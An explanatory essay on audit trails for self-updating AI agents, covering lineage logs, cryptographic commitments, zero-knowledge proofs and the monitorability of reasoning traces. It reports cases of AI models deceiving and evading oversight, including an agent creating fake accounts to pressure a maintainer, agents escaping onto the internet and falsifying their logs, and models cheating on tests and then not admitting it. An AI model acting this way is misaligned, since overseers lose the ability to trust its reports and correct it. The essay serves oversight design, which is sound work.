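# Audit Trails for Learning Agents: Proving That Internal Changes Followed Policy Without Exposing Internal State

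## What does it mean to log how an agent changes, and not what it is thinking?

An audit trail for a learning agent records how the agent has changed since someone last approved it. Learning agents are AI systems, now mostly large language models with tools attached, that carry out tasks for people and keep learning as they do so. A conventional language model does not learn in use, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds, stay fixed after release. A learning agent may retrain some of those weights, write notes into a memory for later use, or rewrite its own instructions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, defines such agents as those whose own observations, actions or feedback update something that they will use again later. Within months, these updates may turn the agent into a different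 system from the one that was approved.

An overseer can check the June agent with a log that shows what kind of change happened each time and whether it obeyed a stated rule, without revealing the agent's internal values. Reading everything inside the agent is another way to check it, but there are reasons not to, including users' privacy and owners' trade secrets.

### An assistant that learns overnight

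One example of a learning agent would be an assistant that books, moves and cancels home-care visits when families and nurses write to it. Each night it retrains a small adapter on the day's conversations. It also keeps a memory file, with entries such as "Mr Okafor prefers mornings". During a conversation it keeps an internal urgency score, a whole number from 0 to 100, which changes with every message and influences whether the assistant offers Thursday's free slot or alerts a nurse at once.

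An adapter is a small set of extra weights that learns while the model's original weights stay frozen. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows in it, so a low-rank change to a layer's weights can change the layer's output in only a few directions. *LoRA* (2021), the standard adapter method, writes the change to a weight matrix as the product BA of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. The small dimension they share caps the rank of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an unrestricted change has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers, while a LoRA change of rank 4 has 32,768.

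The assistant is invented, but its nightly loop comes from a real experiment. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran the loop on small language models for 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night a rank-8 adapter trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one experiment the judge was a second model that read users' reactions. It mistook users politely giving up for success, and three of the five lives collapsed after learning from those attempts on the first night.

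The scheduling assistant has a policy with four clauses:

- The nightly change to any weight matrix has a size of at most ε. Size here is the Frobenius norm: square every entry of the change, add the squares up, take the root.
- The nightly change to any weight matrix has a rank of at most 8.
- No health record enters the training data.
- Urgency never rises above 80.

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) uses limits on size and rank in the same form, for a case where an untrusted party fine-tunes a trusted model and an auditor or regulator has to check the result. The paper measures the change from the original model, while the scheduling assistant's policy measures it from the previous night, so the change can have a higher rank than the adapter. If the adapter has rank 4, tonight's weights differ from last night's by B′A′ − BA, and the difference of two rank-4 products can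 have rank 8. A clause that capped the nightly change at the adapter's rank would reject honest updates.

### One step and its check

*Internal state* means everything inside the agent that shapes its next action: weights, stored memory and instructions, and also its working reasoning and its activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes a message. Write s(t) for the internal state at step t, and x(t) for whatever arrives at that step, be it a message, a tool's reply or a night's batch of training data. One step is then

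s(t+1) = U(s(t), x(t))

where U stands for all the machinery that carries the agent from one state to the next. Text generation and training both draw random numbers. Counting those as part of x(t) keeps U an ordinary function.

*Momentary state* is the part of s(t) that comes and goes within a task, such as the urgency score. An *update* is a lasting change, whether or not it alters the weights. *Macaron-V1* (2026) distinguishes two kinds, training the adapter and choosing a new configuration for the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. A standing instruction to treat reported falls as routine would change the scheduling assistant's behaviour more than most nights of training do, but a log of weight changes alone would not record it. The *lineage* is the ordered history of updates from the approved version to the present one, including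 forks, where a copy is updated separately, and rollbacks to an earlier version.

The *update policy* is the stated rule about which updates are allowed. Formally, it is a check P(s(t), s(t+1)) that either passes or fails. Published models of learning agents include a place for this check. Chen and colleagues attach an authorization condition to each candidate update. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, distinguish the proposed next version from the adopted one. If the proposal fails, the old version stays. Used this way, P blocks disallowed updates before they take effect. An overseer can also run P on changes that have already taken effect, which detects violations but does not prevent them.

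Two clauses of the assistant's policy don't fit this notation well. The ban on health records needs x(t) as a third input to the check, because the weights before and after a night of training don't usually show what the training data contained. The urgency cap applies to momentary state, which may change hundreds of times between updates. P has to run at each change, though the log can record a single combined verdict for the day.

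P also covers only what somebody wrote into it. Chen and colleagues note that passing the check establishes compliance with the controls in force at that step, which may leave out things that users need. Shang and colleagues likewise state that their limits on structure do not guarantee benign behaviour. An adapter of fixed rank stays within a suitable rank limit whatever it learns, so a rank check would have passed the nights of training that ruined the model in Kongsilp's collapsed lives. Across 97 two-week lives, the outcome instead tracked the share of failed attempts among the lessons (a rank correlation of −0.81), which a policy about training data could address but one about matrices could not.

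The *recorder* is the component that writes the log, and it may or may not be independent of the agent. The *overseer* is whoever is entitled to check the agent, whether its operator, an outside auditor or a regulator.

### Three logs of one Tuesday

On Tuesday at 14:10 a woman writes that her father has fallen. The assistant's urgency score rises from 35 to 72, and the assistant books a nurse for 15:00. Later it adds a line about the father's new walking frame to its memory file. That night it retrains its adapter.

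An action log of that day holds the booking's time, patient and nurse, and the message that led to it. Most proposals for agent oversight focus on this kind of record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls for a record of tool calls, file operations, approvals and the like, and "not every latent model state".

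A log of momentary states would record the climb from 35 to 72, and perhaps the reasoning in which the assistant weighed an ambulance against a nurse. In practice, developers often log such material alongside the actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises them to capture inputs, tool calls and outputs together with reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. This is sensible advice for reconstructing an accident, but of the three records, the one it produces reveals the most about the agent and the family.

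A *lineage log* records updates and their verdicts. It has two entries for Tuesday. The first records the kind of update, "memory entry added", and a verdict. The second records the kind "adapter retrained", a pass or fail each for size, rank and training data, and the combined verdict on the day's urgency. Neither entry includes the walking frame, the new weights or the number 72.

More detail in one log does not make up for the absence of another. Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes when an auditor tests a rule against a record: comply, violate, or undecidable. They prove that if the record lacks a field that the rule depends on, the rule is undecidable however many events the record contains. An action log with every booking the assistant ever made has no field for the rank of a weight change, so an auditor cannot use it to decide whether the second clause of the policy was followed.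 Likewise, even a flawless lineage log is not evidence that the nurse arrived.

All of this can be kept in one file. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design in which an agent's rules are part of its logged state, so a self-modification is one more event that an operator can replay or undo. The paper presents this as something the design allows and does not test it on a self-improving agent. The boundary between momentary state and update is less firm than the definitions suggest. A passing judgement that the daughter exaggerates is momentary until the assistant writes it into the memory file, after which it can affect every conversation with her.

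"Lineage logging" is not an established term, and writers on agents already use "lineage" in several other senses. *MemLineage* (2026) uses it for a graph of which memory entries came from which, where one entry is linked to another if it was in the model's context when the agent wrote the other. *LMLineage* (2026) uses it for the connection between each sentence of an agent's output and its source text. In one captured session, it attributes a sentence 72% to the user's prompt and the rest to the model's own knowledge. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) defines a lineage as a signed sequence of agent releases, which is the closest of the three to a history of updates.

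There is no ready-made literature on this problem under another name. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) classifies 435 works related to agents with lasting state. Of these, 153 deal with provenance, mostly as static logging, and only 27 include any mechanism for rolling a change back. The methods have to come from neighbouring fields. Secure logging offers ways to make a record tamper-evident, so that later edits can be detected. Cryptographers have built proofs about training runs and about undisclosed weights, and *Governed Individuation* (2026) uses cryptography to separate what an agent learns from what it may do. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internals mean, privacy theory measures what a summary leaks, and work on AI governance addresses who may see what.

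### Sealing a number

A lineage log must refer to values without showing them. The basic tool for this is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input, from a single number to a whole file of weights, into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same one. An operator can publish the hash of tonight's adapter and, if a dispute arises next year, produce the file and show that it matches. A weight file has too many possible contents for anyone to guess it from the hash.

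A bare hash does not hide the urgency score, because the score has so few possible values. Suppose the recorder publishes H(72), the hash of Tuesday's peak. An observer who knows that scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100 can compute H(0) through H(100) and look for the match. This takes at most 101 hashes, well under a millisecond on a laptop, and doesn't require reversing the hash function.

This mistake is common outside AI too. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, warned in 2024 that hashing does not make personal data anonymous. Social Security numbers have nine digits, so there are at most a billion candidates, and a guess-and-check search now takes seconds. Lecture notes from Stanford University explain more generally that a bare hash is not a safe way to seal a message because the message may have too little entropy, meaning too few plausible values.

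To prevent this, the recorder hashes the score together with a salt, a long random string r, and publishes c = H(72, r). Without r, the observer can no longer find the score by hashing all 101 guesses. The published value c is a *commitment*, which *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* (Rotem, 2023) compares to a locked opaque box. Nobody can see inside the box (hiding), and the recorder cannot change its contents after handing it over (binding). To open the commitment, the recorder reveals 72 and r, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches c.

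Rotem derives bounds for both properties, treating the hash as a perfectly random function. If the salt and the hash are each λ bits long, an observer who makes q guesses can tell two candidate scores apart with a probability of at most ½ + q/(2^λ − q). A cheating recorder who makes q attempts finds two different openings for one commitment with a probability of at most (q² + 1)/2^λ. Binding needs a larger λ for the same level of security because its bound grows with q². With 128 bits and 2^60 attempts, the observer's advantage over chance is at most about 2^−68, while the bound on the recorder's chance of success is about 1 in 256. With 256 bits, the recorder's bound drops to about 2^−136.

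The salt has to stay secret until the commitment is opened. Websites commonly store a salt beside each hashed password, but doing that here would let someone find the score by trying all 101 possibilities. Each commitment also needs a new salt. If a salt is reused, equal scores produce equal strings, and opening one commitment exposes every other made with that salt. Binding stops the recorder from changing its answer later, but the recorder can still commit to 72 when the score was really 91, which is why its independence from the agent matters.

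With only a commitment, an overseer can't check whether the score stayed under 80 without opening it and seeing the score. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that the score stayed under 80 without revealing it. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined such proofs as those that convey "no additional knowledge other than the correctness of the proposition in question". The paper's first example helps show how this might be possible.

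A prover wants to convince a verifier that a number y is not a square modulo n, meaning that no whole number, squared and divided by n, leaves the same remainder as y. The verifier secretly flips a coin, picks a random z and, depending on the result of the flip, sends either z² or y·z², reduced modulo n. If y is not a square, a powerful enough prover can tell the two kinds of message apart and name the coin flip every time. If y is a square, they look alike and the prover can only guess, so it would get twenty right answers in a row about once in a million tries. The verifier ends up convinced, although the prover has told it only the results of its own coin flips. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a dishonest verifier could send 42 instead and learn whether 42 is a square, so they build a more careful protocol to prevent this.

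NIST, the US standards agency, describes such proofs in terms of a statement, an instance and a witness. For the urgency cap, the statement is "the number inside this commitment is between 0 and 80". The instance is the string c, which everyone sees. The witness is the score and its salt, which only the prover holds. An overseer who accepts the proof has narrowed the score from 101 possible values to 81, because the statement itself reveals the range.

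## Why not simply show overseers everything?

An operator could simply tell the overseer the urgency score instead of proving that it stayed under 80. The operator could also disclose everything else inside the assistant. The overseer could then compare last night's weights with tonight's to calculate the size and rank of the change, read the whole memory file, and search the training data for health records. This would require no cryptography, and the overseer would have to take less on trust. Secrecy therefore needs a justification, and the usual justifications vary considerably in strength.

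### What a summary leaves out

The main advantage of full access is that overseers don't have to know in advance which facts will matter. With a lineage log, they can answer only the questions that the policy's writers anticipated. Suppose that in March the assistant writes "daughter tends to exaggerate" into its memory file. In September, she reports that her father is on the floor, and the assistant offers her Thursday's slot. The log entry for March shows only "memory entry added" and a pass, because the policy has no clause about unkind notes. An investigator could find the cause in minutes by reading the memory file, but would find only several hundred passes in the log.

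Under its principle of auditability, the 2026 Singapore Consensus requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. It therefore recommends logging rejected plans and reasoning traces, including how the agent divided up its goal and how retrieved information affected its decisions. A summary would normally omit the rejected plans because they were never carried out. But if the assistant considered deleting a family's complaint and decided against it, its operator would want to know before it handles another complaint.

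*Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Verdicts on whether a change followed known rules are useful for monitoring, but much less useful to an investigator, whose questions depend on what went wrong.

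AISI had its own incident in July 2026, in which a summary failed at the crucial moment. According to *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, published in the journalist's newsletter Obsolete, the Anthropic model Claude Mythos was taking a test of hacking skills when it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it had mistaken for part of the test. It opened several fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. A second AI was summarising the agent's private reasoning, and at one point it returned a refusal instead of a summary, apparently because the reasoning was so deceptive. Anyone who read the refusal would have learned that the agent was planning some kind of deception, but not what the plan was.

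The official record can also be false. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes a case from the same summer in which roughly 1,200 agents told to maximise a benchmark score broke out onto the internet, falsified their command transcripts and edited their action logs. An overseer with only those logs would have read the agents' version of events, but one who could also see the 70,000 messages the agents had sent one another could have compared the logs with the messages.

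### Personal data, trade secrets and attackers

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), however, explains why full transparency is often a bad idea. It covers automated decisions about people, such as tax audits, visas and loans, but most of its objections apply to learning agents too.

One objection is the privacy of the people in the data. Families told the assistant about falls and medicines in order to get a nurse. Each additional reader uses those facts in a way the families did not agree to, and adds another place from which they can leak. The strength of this objection depends on which part of the state is shown. Almost every line of the memory file is personal. The reasoning traces are personal too, since the assistant may consider in them whether an old man has been drinking. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) compares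 logging an AI system's thoughts to monitoring its user's private conversations or journals. An adapter is harder to judge. It contains no sentences, but language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, and someone who has the weights can try to extract them. The rank of a weight change reveals almost nothing about any family. Privacy is therefore a good reason to withhold the memory file, but an operator who cites it to withhold the whole state, including the rank, is claiming too much.

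The trade-secret argument is that weights, prompts and training methods cost money to produce, and disclosure makes it more likely that a rival will get them without paying to develop them. Kroll and colleagues accept this concern as legitimate for commercial decisions, such as offers of credit. But the argument covers only what is really secret. If the assistant runs on a model whose weights anyone can download, only the adapter, the instructions and perhaps the nightly training method are worth protecting. Also, only the operator knows what the sealed part contains, and it has as much reason to call an embarrassing instruction a trade secret as a clever one. For example, it could seal the instruction "Tell families that no nurse is free if overtime would be due" because that instruction is commercially sensitive as well as embarrassing.

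Disclosure can also help people who want to cheat or attack the system. Kroll and colleagues mention tax cheats and terrorists, who could adjust their behavior to avoid an audit or a search if they knew the criteria. A family that knew which phrases raise the urgency score enough to bring a nurse could use them every week. If the family had the model's weights, it could test thousands of wordings in private and keep the one that scores highest.

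Security engineers have long distrusted systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work, because secrets leak and the system then has no other defense. The risk of attack also justifies less secrecy than it may appear to. Cheats benefit from knowing how words turn into scores, so the operator can publish the cap of 80 without much harm. But a full archive of the assistant's internal state, kept for the overseer, would itself be a target, and the most valuable thing a thief could take. The Singapore Consensus repeats a warning from Google that agents' logs may contain sensitive tool parameters and users' inputs, and need protection of their own.

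### Too much to read

People also object that raw state is too large and obscure for disclosure to achieve anything. It is certainly large, since a rank-4 adapter on a hundred matrices, at 32,768 numbers per matrix, comes to about 3.3 million new numbers a night. Someone reading one number per second without stopping would need more than five weeks to read them all.

An overseer would not have to read them, though, because a few lines of code can check the size and rank of the change. For those two clauses of the policy, full disclosure is the easiest check. The objection is stronger when the overseer wants to know what the change means, such as what the assistant now assumes about daughters. Even then, it justifies expecting little from disclosure but not forbidding it.

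The weights can be a trade secret worth protecting even if an auditor can learn nothing from them. A rival can run a stolen model without understanding it, while an auditor has to understand at least some of it.

Suppose somebody could translate the whole internal state into plain statements. Chalmers calls this *thought logging* and sets it as a challenge for interpretability research. A separate system would take in the facts about an AI's algorithm and produce a running list of its beliefs, goals and probabilities. In his example of a chess program, the log lists the goal of winning, an 80% probability that moving the queen to f8 will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and then the move.

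Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network encodes in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it encodes in its weights. Since weights change only through updates, a list of the standing attitudes before and after each night's training would be a lineage log in plain language, and an overseer could read it to learn what the assistant had come to believe. Chalmers calls thought logging a long-term project, for which no broad and reliable technique existed when he wrote.

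Even a perfect thought log could not contain everything. A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for any q, so a full list of its beliefs may be infinite. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to active attitudes, to the most significant ones, or to those that match a search. Each option requires somebody to decide what to leave out. An overseer who rejects summaries because they omit things will have to accept either unreadable numbers or another kind of summary.

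### Reasoning that somebody reads

Most current models put part of their thinking into words by writing a *chain of thought*, a text in which they reason step by step, before they act or answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to treat this text as evidence. First, the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it produces, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to go through the written words. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't strictly need to. Also, in the training the paper describes, developers reward the final answer without judging the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent.

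The argument for keeping traces away from readers depends mainly on that absence of incentive. If readers' reactions get into training, the model may learn to write reasoning that pleases them while behaving as before, and the trace loses its value as evidence. Developers can cause this by grading the reasoning directly, or by accident when the people who rate a model's answers also see its reasoning and prefer answers whose reasoning looks good. Korbak and colleagues discuss letting users see chains of thought so that they can report problems, but make no recommendation either way. Embarrassing traces carry legal and reputational risks, which might push developers into training the reasoning to look safe.

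Traces can also deteriorate for reasons unrelated to who reads them. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies one cause, a training reward that fails to capture what the developers wanted, and lists others, including models that reason internally without words. Keeping traces secret would not prevent either problem. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) found in tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

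The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training procedure that restored much of the monitorability that models' reasoning had lost, including in some models degraded by direct pressure from a monitor. It also made undamaged models easier to monitor on three benchmarks. The procedure uses no feedback from any monitor, so it does not teach the model what a particular monitor checks for.

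On this evidence, reading a trace does far less damage than training on the reader's reaction. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether a model would hide its reasoning merely because it knows it is being monitored. With a conventional model, months may pass between a reader's complaint and the next round of training. The scheduling assistant retrains every night on the day's conversations, so an auditor's remark that appears in a conversation on Tuesday can affect its reasoning on Wednesday. To prevent this, its operator would have to keep everything the overseer writes out of the training data, and the policy could require this.

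A full trace can also lack what an overseer needs. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports on a study in which AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated. Often they did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought, and some wrote almost nothing at the step where they cheated. When AISI asked them afterwards, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

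### The agent's own claim to privacy

The interests discussed so far are those of users, owners and the public. Chalmers asks whether thought logging could also wrong the system whose thoughts it records. Logging a human's thoughts without consent would violate that person's right to privacy. Few people think current AI systems have such a right, because the standard view is that they are not conscious and do not matter for their own sake. But Chalmers thinks there may eventually be AI systems that are conscious and fully reflective, rational agents. These would arguably have a moral status like that of humans, with similar rights, so thought logging might violate their privacy.

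Those conditions are demanding, and nothing suggests that an assistant that books nurses meets them. Even if it did, Chalmers holds that people would still have to weigh the violation against benefits such as preventing harm. If an agent cited its own consciousness as grounds for running without any monitoring, an overseer should refuse.

Long, Sebo and Sims, in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), see the same conflict across much of safety research. Researchers confine AI systems, deceive them, watch them closely and alter them. If the systems had interests that mattered, each of these practices would raise the same ethical questions as it does with humans. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong and recommend looking for measures that serve both. A lineage log might be one such measure, since it lets an overseer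 look for forbidden changes without a running transcript of the agent's thoughts.

Suleyman rejects the premise. He thinks that AI systems do not feel or suffer, that consciousness is very likely confined to living things, and that talk of a model's welfare is a mistake. He also concedes that the science of consciousness is unsettled, so it is hard to see how he can be so certain. His argument about control does not depend on that certainty. He argues that if developers train a system to expect that it may be conscious and have rights, they should expect it to act as though it were entitled to freedoms, and they may then be unable to control it. He has Anthropic in mind, whose training document for Claude describes the model's moral status as uncertain. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in a December 2026 interview, saying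 that telling a model in training that its developers will look after its welfare makes it "extremely difficult to control".

This argument is about what developers teach a model, but an operator can leave thoughts out of a log without teaching the agent anything. Suleyman also does not want to suppress the question. Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* quotes him asking for speculation about an AI's inner life to be "assessed and published separately for public review".

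His complaint about circular reasoning is more relevant to logging. Claude expresses uncertainty about its moral status, but it was trained on a document that does the same, so he argues that its statements on the subject are not evidence. By the same logic, if the scheduling assistant asked an auditor to leave its reasoning alone, the request might reflect only its training data.

### Hidden from whom?

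Several of these arguments are weaker if only an outside auditor sees the internal state. Personal data, trade secrets and security are all reasons not to publish it, since the public includes rivals, thieves and people who want to jump the queue. An auditor with a duty of confidentiality doesn't compete in home-care software and has no relative waiting for a nurse. The remaining risk to trade secrets and security is that the auditor leaks something or is hacked. Governments accept this risk when tax inspectors read company accounts and drug regulators see manufacturing processes. Anthropic accepted some of it in 2026 when it gave the evaluator METR access to internal data.

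Personal data is a stronger reason, because a family can object to a stranger reading about a fall even if the stranger never repeats it. It justifies withholding whatever a given check does not require. An auditor checking the rank of an update does not need to know that Mr Okafor prefers mornings, but an investigator looking into a missed fall does need that family's entries. Also, if a regulator held the full state of every care assistant in the country, a single break-in could expose all of it.

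The worry about reasoning traces applies most to the operator, which trains the agent every night and keeps the traces on its own machines. An outside auditor does not train the agent. The traces can hardly be hidden from the operator, but the policy can forbid training on them. If the agent ever had a claim to privacy, that claim would apply to overseers as much as to the public, though only as one consideration to weigh against others.

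These reasons support a routine check that exposes very little internal state, while still allowing fuller access for overseers who have a particular need for it.

### One rule for every case

Kroll and colleagues gave the first full account of how such a check could work. They argue that disclosing a system's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold the system accountable.

Showing overseers everything is insufficient, partly because code is hard to read. Even experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour from its code, and the code of a machine-learning system shows only how the system learns, while the rule that decides cases comes from the data. Even if everyone could read the rule, a traveller pulled aside for an airport search could not tell whether officials had followed it or chosen her on a whim. Publishing the details of every decision might reassure her,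 but it would expose the health and financial records on which many such decisions rest.

Disclosure is often unnecessary because commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can show that the rule was followed while the rule and the records stay hidden. Suppose that the home-care operator has a secret rule F for deciding who gets a nurse at once. Before it takes any cases, it publishes a commitment to the rule, c = H(F, r), where r is a secret salt. For each family i it publishes a commitment to the facts of the case, c(i) = H(x(i), r(i)), and gives that family its own salt, so that the family can check that the facts are right. It then announces the decision y(i), together with a zero-knowledge proof of the following statement:

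The operator knows a rule F, facts x(i), and salts r and r(i) such that H(F, r) = c, H(x(i), r(i)) = c(i) and F(x(i)) = y(i).

Every proof refers to the same c, and the operator cannot open c to two different rules. A family that has to wait until Thursday therefore knows that the same rule decided everyone else's case, although it has seen neither the rule nor anyone else's facts. Kroll and colleagues call this property *procedural regularity*, which means that an announced set of rules is applied consistently in each case. They apply it to the US State Department's diversity visa lottery, where the rule includes a random draw. Random draws need extra care because an official who makes the draw alone and in secret can repeat it until they like the result.

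Procedural regularity does not make a rule fair, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. The rule F could contain the line "if the name is Okafor, wait until Thursday", and every proof would still succeed. They describe ways to prove some other properties, such as that a lender's rule ignores race. The operator could also open the commitment c to a regulator alone, who would read the rule and find that line without seeing the families' facts.

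This scheme needs one change for a learning agent. In the visa lottery, the same rule applies to every family's case. The assistant's way of deciding changes every night, so a commitment to June's version is out of date by July. The update policy P can stay the same, so it takes the place of the lottery rule, and each update takes the place of a family's case. The operator commits to the state before an update, s(t), and the state after it, s(t+1), and proves that the pair satisfies P.

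Such a proof would not catch the note about the daughter. But the operator can also commit to the memory file and the reasoning traces, in as much detail as the Singapore Consensus recommends, and keep them under seal. If an investigator later has grounds to open them, she can check that they haven't changed since March. Kroll and colleagues stress that designers have far more powerful tools for accountability while building a system than after finishing it. Without a commitment from March, the investigator has nothing in September to check the memory file against.

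## What should each log entry contain?

An investigator can use a commitment made in March to settle a dispute in September only if someone decided beforehand what it should cover. If the operator sealed only the memory file, an investigator who opens it can read the note about the daughter but cannot tell which conversation it came from or whether a person approved it. A good way to choose the fields is to start with the finding the overseer must reach and work back to the facts it depends on.

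Nian and colleagues divide such a finding into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with the policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from later editing. The record must meet a separate condition for each part.

Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs five properties, though they offer no formal proof that five are enough. An action is *recoverable* if the record holds enough to reconstruct it. If a log notes a database call but not the query, nobody can tell from it what the agent asked for. An entry that says "adapter retrained" is of little use unless it identifies the resulting adapter. *Lifecycle coverage* concerns the steps around the action. Suppose that tonight's training changes the weights too much, the check rejects the result, and the training script tries other settings until the seventh attempt passes. A log of only adopted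 updates would omit the six rejected attempts. *Policy checkability* requires every field that the rule refers to, and *responsibility attribution* requires the whole chain from the program that made the change back to the person who authorised it. *Evidence integrity* ranges from no protection to signed entries that an outsider can verify.

### The cost of a missing field

One missing field can make it impossible to tell from the log whether a rule was followed. At the home-care company, Monday night's training data contained no health records and Tuesday night's contained one, but the two log entries look the same because the log has no field for data category. Any procedure for reading the entries must give the same answer for both nights, so it will be wrong about one.

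Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives a general test that a record answers a question only if its contents determine the answer. Janssen argues that a record needs two kinds of information to answer questions about particular events, though a record with both can still be false. It needs a category for each event, such as "health record", and the relation on which the answer depends, such as which message a memory came from or whether an approval was still valid when the agent relied on it.

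Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured the effect of missing fields. They replayed agent runs recorded by other researchers through a program that checks rules about the order of events. Their rules required an approval before any risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads, contain no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs overall and 79.2% of the harmless runs in the banking tasks. The program had treated a missing record of approval as a missing approval. If it had returned "undecidable" instead, it would have raised no false alarms, but it could not have determined whether any payment followed the rules.

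Few existing systems would do better. Nian and colleagues compared earlier approaches to agent safety and auditing and found none that met all five conditions. Only two protected their records against tampering. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. These findings concern security flaws, not missing log fields, so they are only indirect evidence about audit records. A more relevant finding comes from the open-source assistant OpenClaw, where one skill, a stored procedure that the agent can reuse, contained an instruction to edit MEMORY.md, a file that shapes the agent's later behaviour. An attacker could use such an edit to alter the agent without anyone noticing.

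Speed is a poor reason to leave detail out of records. Nian and colleagues report that a firewall that checks every tool call and signs a record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The firewall recorded which component acted, but not the full chain of delegation behind the action. The group built all the tools used for these measurements itself, and nobody has yet used them for a complete audit of a deployed system.

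### From a full state to a few facts

Something has to turn the assistant's full state into the few facts worth recording. This is the *abstraction function*, and choosing it is the central design decision in a lineage log. Write e for everything about one update: the state before it, the data that went in and the state after it. The abstraction function α turns e into a short list of facts, α(e). The list is *sufficient* for a policy P if some rule Q gives the right verdict from the list alone:

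P(e) = Q(α(e)) for every possible update e.

Each log entry should contain enough fields that any two updates with the same field values deserve the same verdict on whether they followed policy. One can test a proposed set of fields by looking for two updates that have the same values but deserve different verdicts.

Kekatos and colleagues give an example of a recorded run with four tool calls: a search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion. For the rule that deletions need approval, they keep only the run's number and two facts in order: an approval, then a destructive action.

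Keeping everything is one of two extreme choices that are always sufficient. Sterling (2026) proposes such a design in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, where the log holds the entire new shared state after each accepted change. The log also records each refused change with the rule it would have broken, a practice worth copying in a lineage log. Sterling leaves the log's confidentiality out of scope.

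The other extreme is to keep only the verdict. An overseer who reads "pass" must then trust that the recorder got it right, with no way to check. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, sets a stricter standard, under which a decision record is complete if someone else can re-run the authorisation from it and check the record for tampering, without access to the agent's reasoning. A lineage log can approach this standard while hiding the values if each verdict comes with commitments to them, so that the operator can prove the verdict later.

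### A running summary and its limits

Many rules apply to an agent's whole history. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a *governance state vector*, a handful of values that the system updates as the agent works so that it doesn't have to re-read that history at every step. The paper's examples are the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far.

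Suppose the home-care company grades data from 0 (public) to 4 (most sensitive). The assistant looks up free slots (grade 1) and then opens a patient's care notes (grade 3), so the vector goes from (1, no, 1) to (3, no, 2). It then checks bus times, which are public, and the vector becomes (3, no, 3) because the highest grade never falls. A nurse gives approval, which changes the vector to (3, yes, 4), and the assistant proposes an email to the family. The email passes the rule that outside messages need approval. Another rule scores the risk of a leak as the highest grade touched divided by the maximum, here 3/4. Both rules can be checked without the patient's name or the contents of the notes.

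Kaptein and colleagues call the vector a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that loses nothing relevant to the question, and say that it is exact for all eight of their example policies. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the claim is plausible because a designer can choose the values to fit the rules. With other rules, the same vector can fail:

- If a nurse must approve the particular message, "yes" is not enough. She may have approved an email with visiting times, after which the assistant proposed one with the care notes. The record has to include what she approved.
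- If nothing from the care notes may leave the company, the grade shows that the assistant opened the notes but not whether the email quotes them. The record needs a link from the email to its sources.
- If one agent reads confidential files and another writes to outsiders, neither agent's history may contain a violation. Kaptein and colleagues keep a shared ledger for such cases.

To check the cap on the assistant's urgency score, the recorder needs only a running maximum. It compares each new score with the highest so far, keeps the larger, and discards the other. From Tuesday's scores of 35 and 72, it keeps only 72. The maximum is enough to check a cap at any level, but not a rule that the score may not stay above 70 for more than ten minutes.

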